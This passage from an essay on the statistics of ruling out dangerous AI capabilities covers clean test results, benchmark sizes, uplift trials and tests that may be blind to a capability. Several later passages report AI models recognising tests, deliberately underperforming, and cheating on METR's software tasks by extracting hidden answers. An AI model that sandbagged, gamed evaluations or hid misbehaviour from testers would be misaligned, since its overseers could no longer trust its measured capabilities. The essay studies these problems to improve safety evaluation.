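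The results must be independent in the sense that, if the model has C and the first test missed it, the second test still has a nine in ten chance of finding it. Running the same questions again the next day doesn't meet this condition. If the second test would miss whatever the first one missed, the odds stay at 1:90.

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the test often gives false alarms. Kaur compares two testing campaigns that both flag 90% of dangerous models. The first also flags 10% of acceptable models, and a single clean result from it divides the odds of danger by nine. The second flags 85% of acceptable models, and five clean results from it divide the odds by less than eight. Developers often publish only how frequently their attacks succeed, which would make the two campaigns look equally good.

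Failing an easy test can be stronger evidence that a model is safe than passing it is that the model is dangerous, as the essay *dangerous capability tests should be harder* also argues. Suppose only 1% of models that have the capability fail an easy test, but half of those that lack it do. A failure then divides the odds that a model has the capability by 50, while a pass roughly doubles them. This makes an easy test very useful for ruling the capability out. But as models improve, even those without the capability start to pass, and the developer has to move to harder tests, where a failure is usually weaker evidence of absence.

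A detection rate of nine in ten is high for a single run. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave AI agents office tasks in a simulated company, starting each run with a fresh copy of the company's database, and compared the database before and after to find irreversible changes made without permission. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that caused damage at least once in the development group, a single run missed the problem 80% of the time on average. The average was 57.5% in a second group of five combinations, but Khurdi considers that group too small to confirm anything. The true miss rate could well be higher than 80%, because a combination that rarely causes damage might not do so in 8 or 16 runs and would then be left out of the average.

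Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task. A developer with the same starting odds and loss ratio for such a fault as for C would need 28 clean runs in a row to rule the fault out.

### The rule of three

Many tests consist of a large number of attempts, each with a small chance of success. If every attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

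(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal. For 520 clean trials it gives 0.58%, close to the exact 0.57%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on software that flags AI-written text, calculates that bringing the bound below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean trials.

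A clean run can support, at most, the claim that an event's rate is below some small limit. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the example of an event with a true rate of 0.5%, which will fail to appear in about one in 150 runs of 1,000 trials. This limit also applies only to the settings that the testers used. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that samples from a model contained no harmful outputs at one temperature and four at another (the temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is).

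It is tempting to treat a 95% bound as if it settled the matter. Suppose C counts as present if more than 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, and the developer records 299 failures in a row, enough to put the bound just below 1%. A model with a success rate of exactly 1% would produce this run about 5% of the time, and a model that could never succeed would always produce it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.05, which takes the developer's odds from 1:9 to 1:180. The remaining probability is about 0.55%, more than five times what its loss ratio allows. It would need 469 failures in a row to reach 1:1,000. (For a model whose success rate is well above 1%, fewer would do.)

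### How rare a harm can a benchmark exclude?

Kaur works out in advance how strong a clean result has to be. Since the odds of presence must end up no higher than 1/L, the likelihood ratio must be no higher than

τ = 1 / (L × prior odds).

She calls τ the evidence threshold. For the hypothetical developer, it is 1/(1,000 × 1/9), or 0.009, so two clean results with a combined ratio of 0.01 are slightly too weak. The colleague who started at 20% needs stronger evidence, a ratio of 0.004, while the one who started at 2% needs a ratio of only 0.049.

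She then compares two hypotheses about a model's rate of harmful outputs. On one, the rate is some elevated value p, and on the other it is half of p, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports claim most often. The likelihood ratio for a clean result on n prompts is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ,

which is close to e^(−np/2) when p is small. The number of prompts needed to reach τ is therefore about −2 ln τ / p, so a harm that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many prompts. Kaur's exact figures are as follows.

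| What a clean result would achieve | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the odds of the elevated rate by 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep the chance that a model with this rate passes below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

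Eight public test sets contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts each, enough to detect fairly common harms. For a harm that would appear in 1 in 100 responses, a clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts divides the odds that the capability is present by almost 14. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the same result multiplies those odds by only 0.77, and a model with that rate would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

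The formula also gives the lowest rate for which a given number of prompts is enough. Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials and asks only that a clean result halve the odds, which gives a rate of about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, no clean benchmark result within that limit is informative by her standard, and she thinks developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

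That figure depends on its assumptions, and it would be higher for most serious decisions because halving the odds is very little evidence. The hypothetical developer has to divide them by 111, which raises the limit to about 9.4 in 100,000 with the same budget. The limit would be half as high if absence meant that the model never succeeds, because telling a rate from zero takes half as many trials as telling it from half that rate. The budget of 100,000 trials is also a judgement about cost, and could change if automated testing becomes cheaper. Kaur does not claim that any particular kind of weapon falls below her limit, because the rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

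Her limit applies to whatever event the testers count. A stricter grader who also counts partial attempts, such as an attack that gets into the network and then stalls, will see more events, so a clean result becomes more informative. But that result is evidence about getting into the network, so the developer still has to work out how often models that can get in can also complete the attack.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful output in 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 1 in 10,000, one harmful output nearly doubles the odds of that rate, while a clean result lowers them by less than 3%. If the elevated rate is 1 in 100, one harmful output is evidence against that rate and divides its odds by about seven, because a model with that rate would be expected to produce about five harmful outputs. This holds only when the two rates being compared are both above zero.

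### Prompts that resemble one another

These calculations treat every prompt as a separate trial, but people who write benchmarks often produce many prompts from one template. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so ten versions give less information than ten unrelated prompts. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between responses within a group. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, and 520 prompts are worth about 274. With groups of 25, it is 3.4, and they are worth about 153. The rule of three would then give a bound of roughly 2% instead of 0.57%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that represents the grouping directly.

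The problem is worse with skilled testers. Someone who sends a model a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second independent trial would require a different tester to start from the beginning. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her method in their own favour by counting each message as a trial.

However, for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts to match one clean result from the campaign that finds 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones. Her limit of 1.4 in 100,000 therefore applies to large numbers of weak trials. A developer with a rare harm to exclude should spend its money on better testers before it buys more prompts, provided it can show that the testers find the capability when it is there. Kaur's method is to try the procedure on a reference model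 known to have the capability. She says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. Without that number, nobody outside the laboratory can calculate the likelihood ratio, which is 1 for a test that cannot detect the capability at all.

Finally, a clean result is evidence about real use only if the test prompts resemble real requests. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 messages from actual users and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the users' messages. She acknowledges that this may not be a fault, because the benchmarks are meant to resemble attacks, and she knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

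### Testing against a stated limit

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the claim of absence as a one-sided test. The evaluator sets a safety threshold for the success rate, runs a number of independent trials, and concludes that the true rate is below the threshold if there are few enough successes. With a threshold of 1% and the usual 5% chance of error, an evaluator could reach that conclusion after 299 trials with no successes or 473 trials with one.

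Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also calculate power, the chance that a model below the threshold passes. A model with a success rate of 0.2%, a fifth of a 1% threshold, would get through 299 trials without a success only 55% of the time. A small test can therefore fail a model whose success rate is below the threshold. When they applied their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the reports' policy claims.

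The sequential test checks the likelihood ratio as results come in and stops once it passes a limit in either direction. When the capability is absent, it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a test of fixed length with the same guarantees. Evaluators must set up this procedure beforehand. Suppose instead that a tester plans 299 trials, treats any success as a mistake in the setup, and starts again until a run is clean. A model with a success rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of a clean run on any one attempt, but an even chance of at least one clean run in 14 attempts. If the tester reported every trial, including those in the discarded runs, anyone could still calculate the correct likelihood ratio.

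Trials with human participants need a different limit, because some people will succeed without AI. The limit should be on how much the model adds, which researchers call uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends dropping the word because it presupposes an improvement and people use it for several things. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as people's performance with the model divided by their performance with ordinary tools. A value of 1 means the model made no difference, and 5 means people did five times as well.

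An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the results would be if the model had no effect. A small trial will often find "no significant difference" even when the model has a large effect. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that an equivalence test starts from the smallest effect that would matter and checks whether the data exclude effects of that size. Researchers have to choose this limit on practical grounds before they see the data. A small trial then makes a claim of safety harder to support, because its range of plausible effects is too wide to fit below the limit.

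In the standard version, the effect must not be too far above or below zero. Researchers run a one-sided test at the 5% level for each side, which is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between the two limits. For a dangerous capability, only the upper limit matters, because the concern is that a model makes novices better at biology. Drug regulators use a one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test, to check that a new treatment isn't worse than an old one by more than a set margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines this test as requiring the upper end of the 95% interval to fall below the margin.

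Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for uplift trials, and want the trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect worth worrying about. They give fivefold uplift as an example of that effect but do not derive it from any estimate of harm. Doubling the number of novices who could make a pathogen might be bad enough to worry about, so a developer should choose its limit on uplift the same way it chooses its loss ratio.

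Vaccaro and colleagues also advise leniency in correcting for multiple comparisons, whereas Bukkapatnam and Karuturi supply such corrections for evaluators who test several capabilities at once. The two recommendations don't conflict, because both make a missed hazard less likely. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss tests for uplift, where a strict correction makes it harder to report a danger. In Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test, a positive result is a finding that the capability is absent, so a strict correction makes it harder to report safety.

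### A trial with novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked with a virus that doesn't cause disease. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

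The researchers decided in advance that the main outcome would be completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a "typical" task by about 1.4.

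An equivalence test is valid only if the limit and the result measure the same thing. Success rates with and without AI give the kind of ratio Vaccaro and colleagues define, but the trial produced several.

| What the ratio compares | Estimate | 95% range | Excludes fivefold uplift? | Excludes twofold uplift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion of the core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Yes | No |
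| Completion of the core tasks, pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | Yes | No |
| Success on a "typical" task, pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | Yes | No |
| Success at growing cells, as observed | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | Yes | Yes |

The first and third rows have the same upper end by coincidence. The first is a confidence interval for three tasks completed together, and the third comes from a model's prediction for a single new task. Both indicate that the trial excludes a fivefold uplift but not a twofold one. The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because 55% of people grew the cells without AI, so the success rate couldn't have doubled whatever the AI did.

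Expressing the limit as a difference rather than a ratio can change the conclusion. Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that AI would raise completion from 18.8% to 40.4%, a difference of 21.6 percentage points and a ratio of 2.15. The observed difference was −1.4 points, with a 95% range from −9.9 to 6.9. The trial therefore excludes the assumed effect as a difference but not as a ratio. Both statements are correct, so someone who wanted to reassure or alarm the public could choose between them after seeing the results.

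That is a good reason to fix the limit beforehand. Hong and colleagues did not do so because they designed their trial to detect a benefit from AI. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) proposes calling limits that researchers read off the data afterwards "exclusion bounds". Such bounds show which effects the data make implausible, but they do not establish that the effect is too small to matter.

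The trial's result can also be expressed as likelihood ratios. Nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. Given a total of nine, and assuming that completions are rare and independent, the probability of this split is about 24% if AI makes no difference, 10% if it doubles the completion rate and 0.7% if it multiplies the rate by five. The result therefore divides the odds of a twofold uplift, relative to no effect, by about 2.5 and the odds of a fivefold uplift by about 33. Both figures are rough, and both are well below the 111 that the invented developer needed for C.

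The pooled model doesn't do much better. Its 95% range leaves a 2.5% chance that the true value is above the upper end, so someone who trusted the model completely could be 97.5% confident that uplift on a typical task is below 2.62. Those are odds of 39 to 1, which are enough for a loss ratio of 39 but far too low for a loss ratio of 1,000.

Hong and colleagues say the trial was too small, given how few people finished. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which at these rates is slightly less than a doubling of the completion rate. If the true rate were 6.6% in both groups, a new trial would need roughly 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of excluding a twofold uplift, about six times as many as took part. Easier tasks would require fewer people but would be further from the harm in question.

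Other results suggest AI helped somewhat. People who had it grew their cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it, so more practised users might have gained more. Newer models might also help more than those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

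## Allowing for tests that miss a capability the model has

After three clean results, the developer's odds that C is present fell to 1:9,000, but this figure assumes that the results were independent. A single fault that made every test miss C would make that assumption false.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, describes an extreme case. SecEval, a multiple-choice test, limited each answer to five tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). The service the auditors used to reach OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests returned error messages. The scoring program treated these messages as answers, found an occasional A, B, C or D in them, and reported 0.3% accuracy. When the auditors raised the limit to 16, accuracy rose to 81.4%. Anyone who treated the first run as 2,189 independent trials could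 have been very confident that the model's success rate was below 1%, although that run contained no answers from the model.

That fault was easy to find because the output contained error messages. Other faults produce output that looks as if the model tried the task and couldn't do it.

### Why clean results can fail together

Testers who give a model too little time or poor tools may see it fail however often they repeat the test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured the effect of time in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far more tokens than usual and let the models submit repeated answers. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million tokens to 10 million raised scores by an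 average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, going from 64,000 to 5 million raised them by 11.9 points. On a medical benchmark and one of the two software benchmarks, extra tokens added only about 0.3 points.

The cybersecurity results are the most relevant to C. In 71 tasks, a model had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The testers told the models whether each attempt had worked, but an attacker would often learn that from the target anyway. Newer models also tended to make better use of large token budgets, so a budget that was enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

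A larger token budget doesn't always raise a model's score. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly used up its tokens, yet a much larger budget barely raised its success rate on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. A low score that stays flat as the budget grows is better evidence of inability than one that is still rising, but it isn't conclusive because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, the testers' own setup can also cause scores to level off.

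Better elicitation does not help when a test doesn't cover the relevant capability. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared public benchmarks with the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI rules. It found 31 questions on offensive cyber operations, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and none on AI research or self-replication. Developers also run private tests on these subjects, so the gap in their own assessments may be much smaller. But if every test of C concerned programming and none involved industrial equipment, they could all miss the same skill.

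Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe such gaps mathematically. They place dangers on a single scale, y, and write r(y) for how sensitive the tests are at each level. The tests yield one estimate, the highest level of danger that they detect. If the model's true level is y₁ and the capability threshold is y₀, the chance that the tests detect nothing above the threshold is

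exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral taken from y₀ to y₁.

Suppose the model is one unit above the threshold. If the sensitivity is 2 throughout that unit, the tests miss the crossing about 14% of the time. If the sensitivity is zero, they always miss it, and adding tests below the threshold makes no difference.

Tests can also fail together because tools improve over time. The claim that C is absent has to hold for twelve months, but the developer's staff can test only with tools that exist now. A better tool can make all their clean results out of date at once, as Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo's early scores. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an observation by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that models which fail without tools often succeed with better tools. The developer can't work out from this how much a released model gains in a year. The results on token budgets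 offer a rough guide, because if tokens become cheaper, ordinary users will be able to afford runs that only well-funded testers can pay for today.

Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Given a random record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors. The researchers asked the models directly, so the results do not establish that models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

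Models that deliberately underperform would be harder to deal with. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that testers could not reliably identify models that other researchers had trained to underperform. The law firm CMS reports in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) that AISI has found that models can sometimes underperform when prompted to, but has no evidence yet that they do so spontaneously.

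*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove that a model has a hidden capability. The developer therefore needs to allow for these possible gaps in its credence without treating them as evidence that the model has the capability.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. They imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, let A be the claim that the argument is sound, and let P(X | A) be the probability of X if A is true. Then

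P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, P(not A) and P(X | not A) are both 1 in 1,000, so the overall probability is about 1 in a million. As with the safety case whose developer was only 99% sure of its figure, nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

Flaws are not rare, even in work that people take seriously. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. A safety analysis for a particle collider in New York took about 30 steps to reach a probability of disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error,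 the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Two researchers noticed and repaired a gap in the argument after the collider had run for five years.

When an argument puts a probability very close to zero, an error is more likely to have made the estimate too low than too high, because almost any other figure is higher. With an estimate of 40%, an error could just as easily have made it too high.

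The hardest term to estimate is usually P(X | not A), the probability of the hazard if the argument fails. For a collider, hardly anyone knows how to begin estimating it. The developer's case is easier, because if its tests cannot detect C, clean results are uninformative and it should keep the credence in C that it had before testing.

### A limit on what clean results can do

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the developer's tests are blind to C, meaning that they would miss it every time, and that this chance is the same whether or not C is present. Otherwise each test independently finds C nine times in ten, as before. If C is present, the probability that n tests all come back clean is

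0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1ⁿ.

If C is absent, the tests always come back clean, so the likelihood ratio equals the probability that they all come back clean if C is present. That probability never falls below 0.02, however many tests the developer runs. If the odds that C is present start at 1:9, clean results can therefore never lower them below 1:450.

| Clean results | Starting at 2% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 20% |
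|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1:415 | 1:76 | 1:34 |
| Two | 1:1,644 | 1:302 | 1:134 |
| Three | 1:2,336 | 1:429 | 1:191 |
| Limit, however many | 1:2,450 | 1:450 | 1:200 |

The formula from Ord and colleagues gives the same result. Blind tests always come back clean, so three clean results raise the chance that the tests are blind from 2% to 2.2%. If they are blind, C keeps its starting probability of 10%, which contributes 0.22 percentage points to the remaining probability of C. The chance that working tests missed C three times adds only 0.01. About 95% of the remaining probability therefore comes from the chance that the tests are blind, which further runs of the same tests cannot reduce.

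At the limit, credence that the capability is absent is about 99.5% for the colleague who started at 20%, 99.78% for the developer and 99.96% for the colleague who started at 2%. The safeguards stay because the lowest of these figures is below the required 99.9%.

The 2% is also a guess. If the evidence allows any value from 0.5% to 5% for the chance that the tests are blind to the capability, the limits run from 1:80 to 1:9,800, or a credence in absence between 98.8% and 99.99%. Someone who reports only the starting range and the number of clean results leaves out an important source of imprecision.

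### Whether tests can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart would object to any such figure because they hold that a model's failure on tests sets no upper bound on its capabilities. They see no principled way to tell whether elicitation was good enough. They also point out that a model with only some of the skills needed for an attack might pick up the others from material in its prompt, which is hard to predict from tests of the separate skills. In their view, more thorough testing can't solve the problem as long as people measure capabilities by observing behaviour.

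Others share part of this view. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests generally could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible harm.

The claim is strongest for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester has elicited. Barnett and Thiergart accept that misuse is different, because testers need only be better than the attackers at eliciting the model's abilities. C concerns misuse by people who can't retrain the model. The developer's staff have an advantage over these people, because the staff can retrain the model and remove its refusals. They lose this advantage if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make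 up the trained model.

The strongest reply to them is to give up on certainty and make a miss unlikely. One way is to leave a safety margin, with the developer keeping its safeguards unless the model fails at tasks much easier than the attack. A modest improvement in tools would then still leave the model short of C. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that easier skills reliably appear before dangerous ones, and note that a better elicitation method could improve both at once. Naptime's jump from 5% to 71% would have crossed a wide margin. Even so, Barnett and Thiergart recommend margins, in the form of limits on development much stricter than reliable tests would require.

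The developer can also fine-tune a test version of the model, training it further on examples of the task. This helps against both weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, training on one correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every model that had learned to underperform, though they warn that these models may be easier to restore than ones that underperform for reasons of their own. Barnett and Thiergart object that testers can't train on examples they don't have. Fine-tuning could therefore support a claim that the model cannot guide known kinds of attack on control systems, but it would give less support to the same claim about kinds nobody has seen.

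Testers can also follow Kaur's advice and test their procedure on a control, a model known to have the capability. A single control would have exposed the fault in SecEval. But testers can't run enough controls to establish a very low miss rate by numbers alone. By the rule of three, the tests would have to find C in all of about 750 controls to put a 95% upper bound of 0.4% on that rate. Taylor and colleagues, who had ten models, say they cannot estimate detection rates.

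Controls are more useful for ruling out particular faults. Suppose the developer attributes half of its 2% to faults that would also have hidden C in a control. If the tests find C in the control, the developer can remove that half, and its limit moves from 1:450 to 1:900. More controls won't reduce the remaining 1%, because it comes from faults specific to the new model, such as the model recognising the test.

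Barnett and Thiergart are right that test results alone do not give an upper bound, since all these measures rely on some judgement about which faults remain. But a failure to find C need not be weak evidence. Even with a 2% chance that the tests cannot detect C, a long run of tests that don't find it divides the odds of C by almost 50. This is enough to treat C as ruled out at a loss ratio of 100 anywhere in the developer's starting range, but not at a loss ratio of 1,000, so how much the dispute matters depends on the stakes.

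### What would settle the case of C

The next table gives the limit on the odds after several possible changes. The developer can rule out C only if all three columns pass 1:1,000.

| Change | Starting at 2% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1:2,450 | 1:450 | 1:200 |
| The chance of blind tests falls to 0.3% | 1:16,333 | 1:3,000 | 1:1,333 |
| Independent evidence with a 10% chance of missing C also finds nothing | 1:24,500 | 1:4,500 | 1:2,000 |
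| The chance of blind tests rises to 5% | 1:980 | 1:180 | 1:80 |

If the chance that the tests can't detect the capability rose to 5%, even the most optimistic colleague would want safeguards, and the disagreement about the starting credence would no longer matter.

Independent evidence looks more promising than trying to reduce the chance that the tests are blind to the capability to 0.3%, since even fairly weak evidence can be enough. Ord and colleagues admire a 2008 analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes. It argued that any black holes would evaporate. It also argued that if they didn't evaporate and could consume the Earth quickly, black holes created by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A mistake about evaporation would not undermine the argument about stars.

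For C, the independent evidence might be an explanation of why the model cannot guide an attack, as long as it doesn't come from the same failed attempts. A second team with similar tools would be less useful. If half of the 2% came from faults that would mislead both teams, and the second team otherwise had a 10% chance of missing C, the developer's limit would be only 1:818. The colleagues' limits would be about 1:4,455 and 1:364, which would still fall on both sides of the threshold.

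Changes outside the tests could also settle the matter. If new evidence lowered the highest reasonable starting credence from 20% to 4.7%, enough clean results would bring everyone past 1:1,000. If electricity suppliers installed manual controls that made an attack much less harmful, the loss ratio might fall to 150, and three clean results would be enough for everyone.

### A judgement without a stable measurement

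In June 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that measures the capabilities of AI models, had to judge OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without a usable result from its main test (METR, 2026). The test used software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the tasks take people from a few minutes to an entire day.

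The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
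| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement, and none works as an upper bound. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting range is more than five years of full-time work.

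This problem affects more than one model. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations and warns that a model may seem to have a capability when it has only exploited the task. Bova and colleagues assume that tests never detect more danger than there is, so their model leaves out this error.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development, and it did not believe that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based these judgments on what the long-term trend in AI capabilities gave it reason to expect and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and hardly at all on the time horizon. The trend and the scores suggested that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones.

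In an earlier, more straightforward case, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement. The measurement itself supported that judgement, since even the top of the range was under six hours.

METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol was probably reasonable, because a model able to automate AI research would probably stand out on other benchmarks too. However, a trend is weak evidence against a sudden departure from it, which a test of the individual model is supposed to detect. The benchmark scores could also share faults with METR's own tests, such as token budgets that were too small. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without guardrails, which should reduce the chance of some shared faults. But it gave no probability for its conclusion, so nobody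 can compare the conclusion with an acceptance threshold.

OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the report. METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to the review. But OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A reassuring report is slightly weaker evidence if an alarming one might not have been published.

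METR found some reassurance in the model's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, since they might have learned to evade detection. The same worry applies to capability tests. If a new model failed every test of C but was also much better at recognising tests, the developer might have to raise its estimate of the chance that the tests cannot detect C, which it had put at 2%. If it raised the estimate to 5%, it would keep the safeguards no matter how many tests the model failed.

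## Adding up doubts across claims, hazards and releases

A developer that has ruled out C still has to consider other hazards, and has to consider C again when it builds its next model. Each verdict may be reasonable even though relying on all of them together would be a mistake. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in their new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that at least one statement in this one is false. These beliefs all seem sensible, but they cannot all be true.

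The lottery paradox depends on knowing that one ticket will win. In Makinson's preface paradox, an author has only past experience as a reason to expect a mistake in the book. The developer's position is closer to the author's. The model may have none of the hazards the developer tested for, but a long enough list of verdicts probably contains a mistake.

Makinson tentatively answered that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole collection is not, so the author would have to change some of them. He called this implication "perhaps unwelcome". In the later *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, he accepts that inconsistent beliefs can be rational, and treats the step from several separate conclusions to all of them together as "lossy".

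Under Kyburg's limit on combining accepted claims, a developer that considers twenty hazards separately and is 99.9% sure each is absent may be only 98% sure that all twenty are absent. Both figures can be correct, but the developer has to know which one its decision depends on.

### When the total matters

Suppose each of the twenty hazards has a loss ratio of 1,000 and its own safeguard, and using each safeguard loses the developer one unit. As in the earlier case of 1,001 models, the developer loses about as much by using none of the safeguards as by using all of them, here 20 units. The developer can therefore decide about each hazard separately, however long the list is.

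Suppose that a single monitoring system, also costing one unit, would protect against all twenty hazards. Without it, the expected loss is still 20 units, so the developer should install it. Leaving it out would be justified only if the remaining probabilities of the twenty hazards added up to no more than about 0.1%, which requires an average credence of 99.995% in the absence of each.

The total also matters when harms make one another worse. A country might recover from one long blackout but not from two at once. The total matters too whenever a developer announces that a model has no dangerous capabilities, since being wrong about a single capability makes that statement false.

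### Seven components at 99.3%

A safety case combines many claims in one argument, so its doubts add up even when it concerns a single hazard. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied this using Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The method breaks a main claim into subclaims until each rests directly on evidence. Side-claims state the conditions under which a step in the argument holds, for example, that a rehearsal of an emergency procedure resembles a real emergency. Before anyone assigns probabilities, reviewers check the logic and look for objections. An unresolved objection leaves every claim above it unsupported.

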